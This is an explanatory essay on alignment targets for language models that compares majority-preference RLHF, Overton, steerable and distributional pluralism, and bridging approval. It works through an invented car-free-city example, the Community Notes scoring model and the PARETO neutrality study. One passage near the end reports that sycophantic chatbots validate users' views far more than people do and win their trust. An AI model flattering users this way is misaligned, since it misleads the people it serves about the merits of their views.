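# Bridging approval compared with other pluralistic alignment targets for language models

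## People who disagree, and what a model should do about it

When a large language model answers a question such as whether a city should close its centre to cars, readers will disagree about whether the answer is good. Some want a recommendation, while others want the arguments on both sides. Supporters of the closure tend to like answers that favour it. The developer still has to train the model towards something, and the alignment target is the rule that determines which behaviour counts as best, given what people want.

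The usual target so far has been roughly the answer that the average rater prefers. Bridging approval instead gives an answer a high score only when people from groups that usually disagree all approve of it. Under three other proposals, a model would set out every reasonable view, adopt whichever view a user asks for, or give each answer as often as some population gives it. Under a fourth, the developer would openly choose the make-up of a jury, predict how its members would judge, and follow the predicted verdict. Which of these targets makes sense depends a good deal on what people disagree about and how their opinions reach the model.

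### How ratings reach a model

A model trained only to continue internet text is poor at answering questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on how developers fix this, includes an example in which such a model continues a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. The model names George W. Bush, then moves on to the governor of Florida, a gambling law and plant breeders' rights. A model with further training answers in two sentences.

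A good part of that further training relies on people's ratings of answers. A rater may score one answer by itself, say from 1 (unhelpful) to 5 (excellent), or read two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. Developers mostly use comparisons, and even where raters can say how much better the winner is, developers often keep only which answer won. Lambert points out that the winning answer need not be correct, since both answers may be wrong.

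Nobody can rate every answer a model might give, so developers train a reward model, a second model that reads a prompt and an answer and returns one number for how good the answer is. The common version ties that number to the raters' choices through a formula called the Bradley-Terry model:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers, and only the gap between them matters. Equal scores mean an even chance, and a gap of 1 means that A wins about 73% of the time. Training adjusts the scores to fit the raters' choices as closely as possible. If 60 raters in 100 prefer A, the gap is about 0.41. Because a single score doesn't record who preferred A, the gap is the same whether those 60 are a random mix of people or all the members of one political party.

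In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer first teaches the language model to answer questions, then collects human ratings and trains a reward model on them. The language model then writes many answers, the reward model scores each one, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

RLHF is now one of several training stages. Developers also train models on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics, where raters' opinions aren't needed. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes two variants of the rating stage. Direct preference optimization trains on comparisons without a separate reward model. In Constitutional AI, people write a list of principles and a language model uses them to do the rating. Neither variant does much to settle which target to train toward, since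 someone still has to make the comparisons or write the principles.

### Five kinds of disagreement

Raters often disagree about which answer is better. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined two large collections of comparisons in which several people had judged each pair of answers. They counted the pairs on which raters favoured different answers, leaving out those where everyone was close to indifferent. These pairs made up 39% of one collection and 24% of the other.

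Some disagreement between raters carries no useful information. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) separates noise, which comes from inattention, slips and unclear instructions, from signal, which arises when a task makes raters draw on their own beliefs and experience. A better procedure removes noise, but it can't and shouldn't remove signal. Other disagreement comes from the wording of the prompt. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) sorts the sources of rater disagreement into the data, the task and the people, and places ambiguity under the data. For example, one prompt in the collections that Zhang and colleagues studied told the model to pretend to be a database server. One answer described the server and the other imitated its command line. Both are fair readings of the prompt, and a clarifying question would have settled which one was meant.

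Set those cases aside and at least five kinds of disagreement remain. They differ mostly in what it would take to settle them.

A model does not need to settle disagreements about taste. Lambert published two chatbots' responses to a request for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish, and a reader could prefer either one without being mistaken. Length and layout are also matters of taste. When asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift, one model wrote 356 words and another wrote 53, and people differ over which they would rather read.

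A disagreement of fact is one that evidence could in principle settle. For example, two people may dispute whether shops lost trade after a neighbouring city closed its centre to cars. The trade figures would settle this, even if neither person ever looks them up.

Evidence alone cannot settle a dispute about value. Two people can agree on all the biology of pigs and still disagree about whether it is wrong to eat them. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) sorts online arguments using the textbook scheme from debate studies, which divides propositions into fact, value and policy. Policy disagreements are mostly a combination of the other two, since a claim that the council ought to do something usually rests on beliefs about what would happen and on a view of what matters.

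People can agree on the facts and on what is fair and still have a conflict of interest. A landlord and a tenant may expect the same effects from a rent freeze and share the same idea of fairness, but the tenant still gains what the landlord loses. Evidence won't help them much, though a bargain or compensation might. Zhang and colleagues list ten causes of disagreement, and none is a conflict of interest, probably because people paid to compare chatbot answers seldom have a personal stake in them.

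The last kind of disagreement is over what counts as harm or offence, including whether the model should answer at all. One prompt in the same data asked for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet. One answer said there were none, while the other began to list some. *PluriHarms* (2026) collected 15,000 ratings of 150 such prompts from 100 people and found that the raters' traits explain part of the variation in their harm ratings.

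Some of these kinds of disagreement are more common than others in the data that developers train on. Zhang and colleagues sorted disagreements from two collections by hand. Length played a part in 38% of cases in the first collection and 44% in the second. Refusals over safety played a part in 16% of cases in the first and none in the second. The shares overlap because a single disagreement can have several causes. The samples were small, and when three of the researchers labelled the same new examples, they agreed only moderately, with a Cohen's kappa just under 0.6, where 1 is perfect agreement. Still, it seems safe to say that most everyday disagreements between raters are closer to taste than to politics, while nearly all the interest in bridging comes from disputes over value and policy.

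It can also be hard to tell whether a disagreement is about facts or values. *Why They Disagree* (2025) examined where opposing arguments diverged in three debates about AI risk. The speakers, mostly experts or people close to the field, disagreed more about what will happen and how the world works than about which outcomes would be good. A method that works from transcripts may miss values that speakers leave unsaid. According to the paper, its procedure reconstructs unstated premises. That helps, but it doesn't show that residents arguing over a road would follow the same pattern.

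### What a target has to settle

Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a survey of work up to 14 October 2026, complain that the field confuses the question of what a model should do about disagreement with the question of whose judgments decide whether it has succeeded. The survey later takes up a third question, how to combine those judgments. A target is not clearly defined until all three have been answered.

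A model can be judged on a single answer, as in ordinary RLHF, on a set of views, or on how often it expresses each opinion. For a set of views, the test is whether any view is missing and whether real people hold each one included. For frequency, Ziems and colleagues propose that if 70% of a population holds an opinion, the model should express it 70% of the time. A model that always expressed that opinion would please the majority with each answer but fail the frequency test badly.

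The people who rate answers for a living are not representative of the public, and Ziems and colleagues note that the project manager or client often decides which values the raters apply. Even with a good sample, a model can match the population as a whole and still be wrong about the groups within it. Wu and Bodhwani show this with a made-up example of two equal-sized groups, in which 80% of one group and 20% of the other choose option A. A model that swaps the two figures predicts 50% for the whole population, which is exactly right, but is off by 60 percentage points for each group.

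Combining the judgments involves a good deal of politics. If all the approvals are added up, a large group will usually outweigh a small one. Scoring each answer by its least satisfied group can let a small group block an answer that nearly everyone else likes. Wu and Bodhwani observe that under equal weighting of perspectives, which sounds fairer than either rule, splitting one perspective into two increases its influence even though nobody has changed their mind. They accept that several such rules are defensible, but ask developers to make clear whether they are estimating what people think or deliberately transforming it.

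The standard vocabulary for pluralistic alignment comes from Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, a roadmap for the field. They argued that RLHF fits models to an "average" human preference and so treats human variation as noise, and they named three alternatives. Under Overton pluralism, an answer sets out all the reasonable views on a question. A steerable model faithfully takes up a particular view when asked to, and a distributional model gives each answer as often as a population does. Wu and Bodhwani still classify the literature by these three kinds, and by whether the judgments that count are those of a whole population, a country or region, or a subgroup. Twenty-nine works met their conditions for inclusion in this grid. Some appear in more than one cell, so there are 38 entries, of which 18 are distributional, 16 steerable and only 4 Overton. The entry rules are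 strict, so the counts are a rough guide to where the effort has gone.

Bridging approval is not one of the three pluralistic targets. The closest the survey comes is a short passage on broad agreement and the welfare of the worst-served group. Wu and Bodhwani treat these as worthwhile aims of a different kind and warn that neither reliably preserves the full range of disagreement. Leaving bridging out seems right, because the three targets mainly describe what a model should produce, while bridging combines people's judgments of what it did produce. A developer could write an answer that covers every reasonable view and then check whether opposing groups approve of it. For the same reason, bridging and Overton pluralism are not quite directly comparable.

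### The car-free centre

The differences are easier to see in an example with invented residents and numbers. The question is whether a city should expand its car-free streets, which is close to one Wu and Bodhwani use as an illustration.

A developer asks 100 residents about closing the city centre to cars. Sixty are for it and 40 are against. Fifteen of the 100 have limited mobility, and of those, 6 are for the closure and 9 are against. These 15 care most about exemptions, including who may still drive in and how close to the door they can get. The residents disagree over facts (the effect on shops), values (what a city centre is for) and interests (some would bear a cost that others wouldn't).

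The developer then shows everyone four answers that a model might give. Answer P argues for the closure and Q argues against it. R is a vague compromise about balancing everyone's needs. S sets out three positions: close the centre, keep it open, or close it with exemptions for people who cannot manage without a car. Each resident approves or disapproves of each answer.

**Approvals of each answer, by group (invented figures)**

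| Answer | For, other residents (54) | For, limited mobility (6) | Against, other residents (31) | Against, limited mobility (9) | Total (100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P: argues for the closure | 52 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 58 |
| Q: argues against it | 5 | 1 | 28 | 8 | 42 |
| R: vague compromise | 32 | 1 | 21 | 1 | 55 |
| S: sets out all three positions | 24 | 6 | 12 | 8 | 50 |

Approving an answer means judging it good or fair, which is different from endorsing a statement (agreeing with what it says). Three of the 31 opponents without limited mobility approve of P, perhaps because they find it an honest case for something they will still vote against. Residents can approve of more than one answer, which is why the totals add up to 205.

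The same 100 residents split 60 to 40 by whether they support the closure and 15 to 85 by whether they have limited mobility, and the developer has to decide which split to record. A developer who records only the first will see that 30 of the 60 supporters and 20 of the 40 opponents approve of S, but not that 14 of the 15 residents with limited mobility do.

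## Approval across opposing groups as a target

If the developer only counts approvals, answer P wins with 58 out of 100. But 54 of those 58 people support the closure, and only 4 of the 40 opponents approve of P. Bridging approval requires approval from both sides, so P scores badly on it. The idea of bridging approval came from work on social media feeds.

### From ranking posts to scoring answers

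Feeds mostly show people whatever they are likely to click on or argue about, and posts that attack the other side tend to do well. *Bridging-Based Ranking* (Ovadya, 2022) proposed rewarding posts that varied audiences receive well, even on divisive topics. In one example, which compares two articles about immigration, an engagement-based feed promotes whichever keeps people on the app, often the angrier one, while a bridging feed promotes the one that helps the two sides understand each other. Ovadya was concerned mainly with what writers and politicians have reason to produce, and less with what any one reader sees. This concern applies fairly directly to language models, since the reward in training affects what a model learns to write.

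*Bridging Systems* (Ovadya and Thorburn, 2023) defines the goal of bridging as more mutual understanding and trust across divides, which leaves room for productive conflict. It warns against reading this as an attempt to move everyone to a uniform middle position. By this definition, bridging would succeed if supporters and opponents of the car-free centre came to understand and trust each other more, even if they never agreed.

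Designers can't measure mutual understanding each time someone reads a post, so they usually measure "diverse approval" instead, which is approval of the same item by people who would normally disagree. Ovadya and Thorburn call this a heuristic and say that the evidence for its validity is limited. An item can win diverse approval without increasing understanding. Puppy videos please everybody but do nothing for political debate, and people on the left and right can share a prejudice against a small minority. Another proxy, showing people more posts from the other side, looks worse because some studies suggest that it can increase division. A high bridging score is therefore evidence of approval, and a developer who wants understanding would have to test for it separately.

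### Group approval rates: the lowest and the product

The simplest formula takes the approval rate in the least satisfied group. Konya, Thorburn and colleagues (2025), in *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground*, write it roughly like this:

a_min(s) = the smallest value of a(s, G) across all groups G

For an item s that people judge and a group G, a(s, G) is the share of the group that approves of s (or agrees with it, if s is a statement). The maximin rule chooses the item with the highest a_min, which is the lowest a(s, G) across the groups. Someone has to decide in advance which groups count.

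Polis, an online consultation tool that has informed digital policy in Taiwan, multiplies the group rates instead. Its score is called group-aware consensus:

GAC(s) = P(agree | g₁, s) × P(agree | g₂, s) × … × P(agree | g_k, s)

There are k groups, g₁ to g_k, and P(agree | g₁, s) is the estimated chance that a random member of the first group votes "agree" on statement s. Polis derives the groups from the votes, so it doesn't need a list of them beforehand. It places people who voted similarly close together on a two-dimensional map, then divides the map into clusters.

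Both formulas are easy to apply to the car-free example, with supporters and opponents of the closure as the two groups.

**Bridging scores for the four answers (invented figures)**

| Answer | Total approvals | For (60) | Against (40) | Lowest group | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P: argues for the closure | 58 | 90% | 10% | 10% | 0.09 |
| Q: argues against it | 42 | 10% | 90% | 10% | 0.09 |
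| R: vague compromise | 55 | 55% | 55% | 55% | 0.30 |
| S: sets out all three positions | 50 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0.25 |

R wins under both formulas, with S second, and P drops from first place to joint last. This reflects somewhat poorly on bridging because the winning answer has the least content, a milder form of the puppy video problem. The result also depends on dividing residents by their view of the closure rather than by, say, mobility.

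The formulas can rank the same answers differently. Suppose one answer has 60% approval in both groups, and another has 55% in one group and 90% in the other. Maximin ranks the first higher because it compares only the lowest approval rates, 60% and 55%. The product ranks the second higher, at about 0.50 against 0.36, because it also includes the higher approval rate. The product also falls as the number of groups rises. Approval of 85% in every group gives 0.72 with two groups but only 0.44 with five, so a cut-off from one consultation is of little use in another with a different number of groups.

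### The Community Notes model

The best-known bridging score in use belongs to Community Notes, a feature of the social network X that began as Birdwatch when X was still Twitter. Volunteers write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate the notes as helpful or not. X tells its users that a note appears in public once enough contributors "from different points of view" have rated it helpful. The platform has no register of anyone's point of view, so it has to work this out from how people have rated notes in the past. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, give the formula:

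r̂_un = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u · f_n

- r̂_un is the predicted rating that user u gives note n, where 1 means helpful and 0 means not helpful.
- μ is the general tendency of raters to call notes helpful.
- i_u is the leniency of this particular user.
- f_u is the user's position on the main line of disagreement, and f_n is the note's position on the same line. Their product is positive when the two are on the same side and negative when they are on opposite sides.
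- i_n, the note's intercept, is whatever helpfulness remains after the other terms have done their work. This is the note's score.

Fitting the model means finding the values that best predict the actual ratings, with a penalty for large values. The penalty on μ, i_u and i_n is five times the penalty on f_u and f_n (0.15 against 0.03), so the model explains ratings by shared viewpoint as far as possible before it attributes them to the note itself.

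In an invented example, μ is 0.45, every rater has average leniency, and each rater's position is either +1 or −1. Two notes both have 90% helpful ratings, so the model has to account for 0.45 above the baseline for each. Everyone who rated the first note is at +1, so the model can explain the extra 0.45 through the note's position, its intercept or a mixture. The exact fit with the smallest total penalty puts 0.375 into the position and 0.075 into the intercept. The second note's raters come equally from both sides. Giving that note a position would raise the prediction for one side and lower it by the same amount for the other, which wouldn't improve the fit, so the whole 0.45 has to go into the intercept.

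In the 2022 version, a note needs an intercept of at least 0.40 to count as helpful. At −0.08 or below it counts as not helpful, and anything in between needs more ratings. Only the second note in the example would pass. Both would have passed under Birdwatch's earlier rule, which required 84% of ratings to be helpful, regardless of who gave them.

After a first round of scoring, the published procedure also drops raters whose early ratings matched the provisional labels less than 66% of the time, then fits the model again. Together with a filter based on the notes people have written, this removes about half of the raters. The step is meant to stop very low-quality raters from influencing the scores, but it presumably removes some honest dissenters as well.

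In 2024, Konya and colleagues used the intercept alongside maximin to look for common ground among more than 100 Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders. With many demographic groups, one poor estimate for a small subgroup can give a statement a low maximin score even if it has support across the main divide, so they also shortlisted statements that scored well on the Community Notes model. At least 84% of participants on each side agreed with the final joint statements.

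There is reasonable evidence that the Community Notes score does what its designers intended. Wojcik and colleagues surveyed 7,387 Twitter users in December 2021 and found that notes chosen by the model seemed more helpful than those chosen by baseline methods, by about 3 percentage points among Democrats and 10 among Republicans. Compared with people who saw no note, people who saw the model's notes were 41% less likely to agree with the misleading post, and people who saw notes chosen by the 84% rule were 22% less likely. However, the team also used that survey to choose between algorithms, which tends to overstate how well the chosen one performs. In a larger survey the following April, the reduction was 26%.

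Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026), in *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*, compared 8,805 notes and 4,367 contributors from before and after the platform switched to the bridging model on 28 February 2022. The raters' estimated positions became less split into two camps, including among people who were active in both periods, but the share of negative interactions rose from 0.32 to 0.39. Independent evaluators gave the later notes higher marks on average, though with only 160 notes the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.155). The platform was growing at the same time and there was no control group, so the bridging model may not have caused any of these changes.

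Bertani and colleagues also found that the bridging model settled the status of fewer notes than majority rule did. This is tolerable for Community Notes because a post can go without a note. A chatbot usually has to reply, so a developer who trains on a bridging score will often choose the best of several answers that no group likes very much.

### Choosing a model's principles

Cross-group scores can be applied to the rules that a language model follows. In Constitutional AI, a developer normally writes these rules. For *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked the public to write them. They recruited 1,002 US adults, representative by age, gender, income and geography, after screening out people unfamiliar with generative AI. Participants proposed rules for a chatbot on Polis and voted on each other's proposals. They cast 38,252 votes, and 275 statements remained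 after moderation.

Polis found two opinion groups. The researchers ranked the statements by group-aware consensus and took the highest-ranked ones until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in the constitution Anthropic used for its Claude models. The resulting cut-off was 0.723. With two groups, a statement needs agreement from at least 72% of each group to reach that score, or about 85% of each if both groups agree at the same rate. The researchers then merged duplicates and reworded the statements as instructions, so that "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".

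"Collective Constitutional AI" trained two otherwise identical models, one on the public's constitution and the other on Anthropic's. The two documents shared about half of their ideas, but the public's put more weight on impartiality and on accessibility for disabled people. The models did about equally well on tests of general knowledge (72.3% and 72.4%) and school mathematics (85.6% and 85.2%). The public model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test. It matched the opinions of US groups across the political spectrum 2 to 3 points less well, probably because it more often declined to give an opinion. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, however, it explained the scientific consensus, while the other model refused to answer.

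The models did not differ significantly in helpfulness when human raters compared them side by side. The harm scores were 0 for the public model and 22 for the other, a barely significant difference. Huang and colleagues call this score harmlessness in their text and harmfulness in their table, so it's unclear which model was less harmful.

These results provide little evidence about bridging itself, because the experiment compared the public's principles with a company's and never compared group-aware consensus with a plain majority count of the same votes. The choice of formula may not have mattered much anyway, because participants mostly agreed about how a chatbot should behave, and most counting rules pick similar winners when people agree.

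*Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (Konya, Schirch and colleagues, 2023) developed policies for how an AI assistant should handle vaccines, medical advice and wars. For each topic, 250 to 300 Americans discussed how the assistant should behave and voted on each other's responses. Software predicted the missing votes, since nobody could vote on thousands of responses. The team took the responses with the highest maximin agreement across demographic groups, had GPT-4 turn them into draft policy clauses, and revised the draft with experts and a second group of the public. Another 1,000 people then voted on the result.

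**Support for the three AI policies in the final vote**

| Topic | Overall support | Lowest support in any demographic group | Cost of recruiting participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 75% | 70% | $12,000 |
| Wars and conflicts | 81% | 75% | $9,651 |
| Vaccines | 78% | 72% | $9,544 |

Support in the least supportive group is only 5 or 6 points below overall support, even on vaccines, and each run took about two weeks. But the process favours what people can agree on. The researchers acknowledge that it doesn't directly handle questions where no consensus exists and someone still has to decide. They also produced only written guidelines, and did not test whether people would like the answers of a model that followed them.

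### Endorsing a statement and approving an answer

In both projects, people voted on whether they agreed with a statement, so they were endorsing the statement rather than approving an answer. People can approve of an answer without giving up their own position or accepting every view in it.

Whether bridging requires endorsement or only approval determines how much it can do on a contested question. Every supporter of the car-free centre endorses the statement "the city should close its centre to cars" and no opponent does, so it scores zero under both maximin and the product. A statement that ambulances must be able to get in would probably score close to 1, but both sides already agreed on that. Requiring endorsement from both sides therefore limits the model to points that were never in dispute. Approval is less demanding. Half of each side approves of S, which describes the dispute in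 full, and they can do so without changing their minds about the closure.

Endorsing a principle doesn't guarantee approval of the answers it leads to either. Supporters and opponents might all agree that a chatbot should be balanced but disagree about whether S is balanced. The constitution built by Huang and colleagues contains many principles like this, including an instruction to be as unbiased and objective as possible on any topic.

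Community Notes is closer to approval, since raters judge whether a note is helpful. In their survey, Wojcik and colleagues asked people whether a post was accurate and, separately, whether they agreed with its main claim. The two answers were only moderately correlated (0.45), and less so among people who had seen a note (0.29). The researchers suspect that some people accept that a specific claim is wrong but still feel that the post is right about something larger. The wording of a rating question therefore probably matters.

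The best evidence for chatbot answers comes from *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026). American participants stated their position on an issue such as abortion or gun control, then read an AI answer and said whether they approved of it. On all 20 issues, at least one answer won high approval from both sides, even though the sides disagreed strongly about the issue. The study's target is maximum equal approval, meaning an answer that both sides approve of equally and that nobody can change to raise one side's approval without lowering the other's.

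### Training on cross-group approval

Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, propose using the Community Notes score to train a language model that writes notes. The model's reward for each note would be the intercept that the note is predicted to earn from a varied set of raters. They call this reinforcement learning from community feedback, and it differs from ordinary RLHF only in that the reward model outputs this predicted intercept. Human raters would still decide which notes the public sees.

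Language models can already write notes that do well with this kind of audience. In a field trial on X, *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026) found that raters on the left, in the middle and on the right all rated notes by language models more positively than notes by people. Training directly on the score is riskier than measuring it afterwards. Li and colleagues warn that notes could become bland and alike, and a model trained to maximise predicted approval has many chances to learn that vague notes score well, so in the car-free example it would learn to write R.

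MaxMin-RLHF, a method that trains a model to raise the reward of its worst-served group, applies the maximin rule to more general preferences. Other training methods aim at political balance without measuring anybody's approval. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) uses a language model as a judge to rate each answer from 1 (left-leaning) to 5 (right-leaning), and the reward is highest at 3. An unhelpful answer earns no reward, which discourages the model from giving noncommittal answers. This method costs little and may well produce answers that both sides like, but the score reflects the judge's estimate of the political middle. A developer would still have to ask conservatives and liberals whether they approve of the answers.

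## Equal approval from both sides as a definition of neutrality

Asking both sides whether they approve of an answer is also a way to define political neutrality. *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) draws on Wikipedia, whose editors aim for articles in which all the main parties to a dispute find their own view presented accurately. Stray rejects two more obvious definitions. One is that a neutral model never changes anyone's mind, but such a model would have to hide good arguments and relevant facts whenever they were likely to persuade. The other is that a neutral model gives only true facts, but it could still mislead through what it leaves out.

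Stray turns this definition into a survey that asks people on each side whether an answer fairly represents their view among others. The neutral answer is the one with maximum equal approval, though even that approval may be low. Stray guesses that the best answer on whether the war in Gaza is a genocide might win approval from only 20% of each side, because people with strong views tend to see even careful coverage as biased against them.

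### Finding the point of equal approval

For a given prompt, each possible answer has two scores, s₁ and s₂, one for each side. A score can be the share of a side that approves of the answer, or the side's average rating of it.

The first step is to discard any answer that another answer beats, meaning that one side likes the other answer more and the other side likes it at least as much. The answers that remain form the Pareto frontier, where one side's approval can rise only if the other's falls. The second step is to choose the answer on the frontier with the smallest imbalance:

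y* = the answer y on the frontier for which f(s₁(y), s₂(y)) is smallest

In the car-free table, R has 55% approval from both supporters and opponents and S has 50% from both, so S drops out. P and Q stay on the frontier despite winning only 10% of one side, because no other answer matches their 90% on the other. Of the three remaining answers, only R has equal scores, so it is the maximum equal approval answer. Without the first step, S would tie with R, and so would an answer that nobody approved of. The result might change with Stray's original survey question, because R is probably too vague to represent anyone's view, while S sets out all three positions.

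The function f can measure imbalance in at least three ways:

- the difference, |s₁ − s₂|
- the ratio, |log(s₁/s₂)|
- maximin, −min(s₁, s₂), which is smallest when the lower score is highest

Minimizing the absolute difference between the two sides' approval scores, minimizing their absolute log ratio, and maximizing the lower score (maximin) all select the same answer if the frontier contains a point where the scores are equal. The difference and the log ratio are both zero there. Because the frontier always slopes downwards, there can be at most one such point, and moving away from it in either direction lowers one of the scores, so maximin selects it too. Stray and colleagues expect this point to exist on most questions, since small rewordings can shift approval slightly towards either side.

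In theory, then, maximum equal approval is the maximin rule with a new justification. But the rules can disagree when researchers test only a few answers, as they do in practice. Suppose the frontier has two answers, and the two sides score the first 0.60 and 0.80 and the second 0.72 and 0.59. The second is more even by both difference and ratio, so those measures favour it. Maximin favours the first, because its lower score is 0.60 rather than 0.59.

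### The PARETO study

Stray and colleagues tested the definition on 7,434 Americans and released the results as a dataset called PARETO. They chose 20 issues that depend mainly on values and excluded disputes of fact, because people may approve of something false. For each issue, they used a standard polling question to divide people into two sides.

Each issue had ten prompts from Reddit, ranging from neutral questions to loaded ones such as "Why isn't affirmative action racist?" Five models (GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 and Llama Maverick) gave their default answers to all 200 prompts. For each prompt, GPT-5.4 also wrote an answer for each side and a balanced answer, for a total of 1,600 answers. The balanced answers followed a template with an opening, a paragraph of equal length for each side, and a closing that discussed the trade-offs without taking a side.

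Each participant read one answer on each of four issues, without knowing which model had written it. They rated their agreement with seven statements, including "I approve of this AI response". The researchers converted the ratings to a scale from 0 (strongly disagree) to 1 (strongly agree) and averaged them. A score of 0.60 therefore doesn't mean that 60% approved. A group would score 0.50 if everyone chose the neutral midpoint and 0.75 if everyone chose "agree".

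**Approval in the PARETO study, averaged over 20 issues**

| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side | Issues on the frontier | Issues as the equal-approval point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, default | 0.64 | 0.70 | 65% | 10% |
| Gemini, default | 0.62 | 0.69 | 35% | 15% |
| GPT, default | 0.60 | 0.72 | 75% | 15% |
| Grok, default | 0.60 | 0.61 | 5% | 0% |
| Llama, default | 0.59 | 0.70 | 50% | 0% |
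| GPT, conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 | 85% | 0% |
| GPT, liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 | 70% | 0% |
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | 85% | 60% |

On every issue, at least one type of answer scored above 0.60 with both sides. The best answers reached 0.70 with both sides on hate speech and school vouchers, and scored lower on abortion and healthcare. A score of 0.60 is fairly mild approval, less than halfway from the midpoint to "agree", but it's a real improvement on answers written for one side, which averaged below 0.50 with the other.

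The balanced answer came closest to equal approval on 12 of the 20 issues under all three measures of imbalance. It was on the frontier for 17 issues, which is less impressive because the conservative answer was too. An answer that one side strongly approves of can reach the frontier because other answers rarely score higher with that side. Grok's default answers had nearly equal average scores but reached the frontier on only one issue. They also leaned towards liberals on some issues, such as abortion, and towards conservatives on others, such as deportation, and these leans mostly cancelled out in the averages.

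Readers approve of a balanced answer somewhat less than one that takes their side. The average loss in approval was under 10% for both sides, but conservatives' approval fell by 26% on abortion and liberals' by 14% on police funding. A coverage score such as OvertonBench would not detect this loss, because adding a view never lowers the score. Stray and colleagues attribute the large losses to people who disapprove of including the other side at all, since both sides always got the same space. That's plausible, but equal space doesn't guarantee equally good arguments. Fairness ratings fell by at most 2% on average, which implies that people found an answer arguing only their own side about as fair as one that gave both.

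Four of the five default models won more approval from liberals than from conservatives, and GPT had the widest gap. The balanced answers don't show a similar gap, so it is unlikely that conservatives simply trust AI less. On school vouchers and hate speech, though, most of the default answers won more approval from conservatives. Answers to loaded prompts also won less approval than answers to neutral ones, so a test that used only neutral survey questions would probably overstate approval of the models.

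Some participants rejected balance itself. After reading a balanced answer on school vouchers, one wrote that "There are not two sides of this coin" and that the voucher supporters were wrong. Such complaints of false balance were rare. Participants strongly disliked only 4% of the balanced answers they read, and about a tenth of those cases included the complaint, or roughly 15 of some 3,700 readings. Many more of the people who disliked a balanced answer, 45%, called it one-sided. The small number of objectors doesn't show that they are wrong, because an approval survey is based on the assumption that both sides deserve a hearing.

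The study also fixed the two sides in advance. On abortion, it grouped people who wanted it legal in most cases with those who wanted it legal in all cases, so an answer could do well with that side while annoying part of it. But choosing sides separately for each issue helped, because most participants gave a mix of liberal and conservative positions, and opinions on labour unions and the death penalty fitted the usual left-right divide rather poorly.

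The frontier in the study is only the best of eight types of answer, each averaged over ten prompts, and a ninth type could do better. About 186 people rated each type on each issue, or perhaps 90 on each side, so small gaps on a single issue could be due to chance. GPT-5.4 wrote all the balanced answers, and another model might have written better ones. All the participants came from one online panel in the United States. They rated each answer once, right after reading it, and the answers were replies to other people's questions. The results are good evidence that an even-handed template can win similar, moderate approval from both sides in that setting, but weaker evidence about how much approval is possible or how long it would last.

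### Whether equal approval keeps people's trust

Stray and colleagues justify the definition by arguing, from research on conflict, that the purpose of neutrality is to keep the trust of both sides. They would rather have a source that everyone trusts than rival sources each trusted by only one of the hostile groups. They accept that some AI systems should argue for causes, but want a number of widely used ones to be neutral.

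In the published study, people who approved of an answer also tended to say that they trusted the AI and would use it again. But participants gave all these ratings in one sitting, and they agreed less with the statements about trust and future use than with the statement about approval. *Politically Neutral AI*, a research proposal by Stray (2025), included a more direct test, in which some participants would read a description of the neutrality rule alongside the answers. It also included a test of whether the answers changed people's opinions. The published study reports neither test, so it is still unclear whether people would trust a model more or less if they knew that its developer had trained it to win equal approval.

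People may also trust a chatbot for agreeing with them. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) cites a finding that sycophantic chatbots validate users' views almost 50% more than other people do, and that users trust and prefer them. The PARETO scores show a similar pattern. A model that gave each side its own one-sided answer would score 0.74 with conservatives and 0.75 with liberals. These scores are nearly equal, and both are higher than the balanced answer's score with either side. Maximum equal approval excludes this strategy only because it requires both sides to judge the same answer. The case for neutrality therefore also depends on the claim that it is valuable for opponents to share a source.

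The evidence that AI will split the public into groups with separate sources is weak. Stray and colleagues cite Kelley and Riedl's *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) on this danger, but that paper measures how models behave when they have information about the user. Personalised models gave more emotional validation in every setting. They also abandoned their positions more easily in debates, but became more independent when giving personal advice. These results don't show whether people who use personalised chatbots drift apart.

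Research on mediation supports the argument less than it might seem. Stray and colleagues cite Kydd (2003), *Which Side Are You On?*, for the link between neutrality and trust, but in Kydd's model neutral mediators have trouble being believed. A mediator who wants only peace has a reason to tell each party that its opponent will fight unless it gives way, whether or not this is true, so neither party should believe the warning. A party can believe the same warning from a mediator who shares its interests. Kydd's example is Serbia in 1999, which took a warning about a NATO invasion seriously because it came from Russia. In a later model, Kydd (2006) found that mediators with moderate views of their own can build trust, while biased ones and those who want only cooperation cannot. Mediators who want to keep a reputation for honesty can overcome a limited amount of bias or indifference.

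A chatbot trained only for equal approval is a little like the mediator who wants only peace, since readers might suspect that its answers play down whatever would upset them. The comparison is loose because Kydd's first model concerns private information about whether an opponent will fight, whereas readers can check many of a chatbot's arguments themselves. They can also learn from its record over many answers, and a survey that measures approval once cannot capture this reputation.

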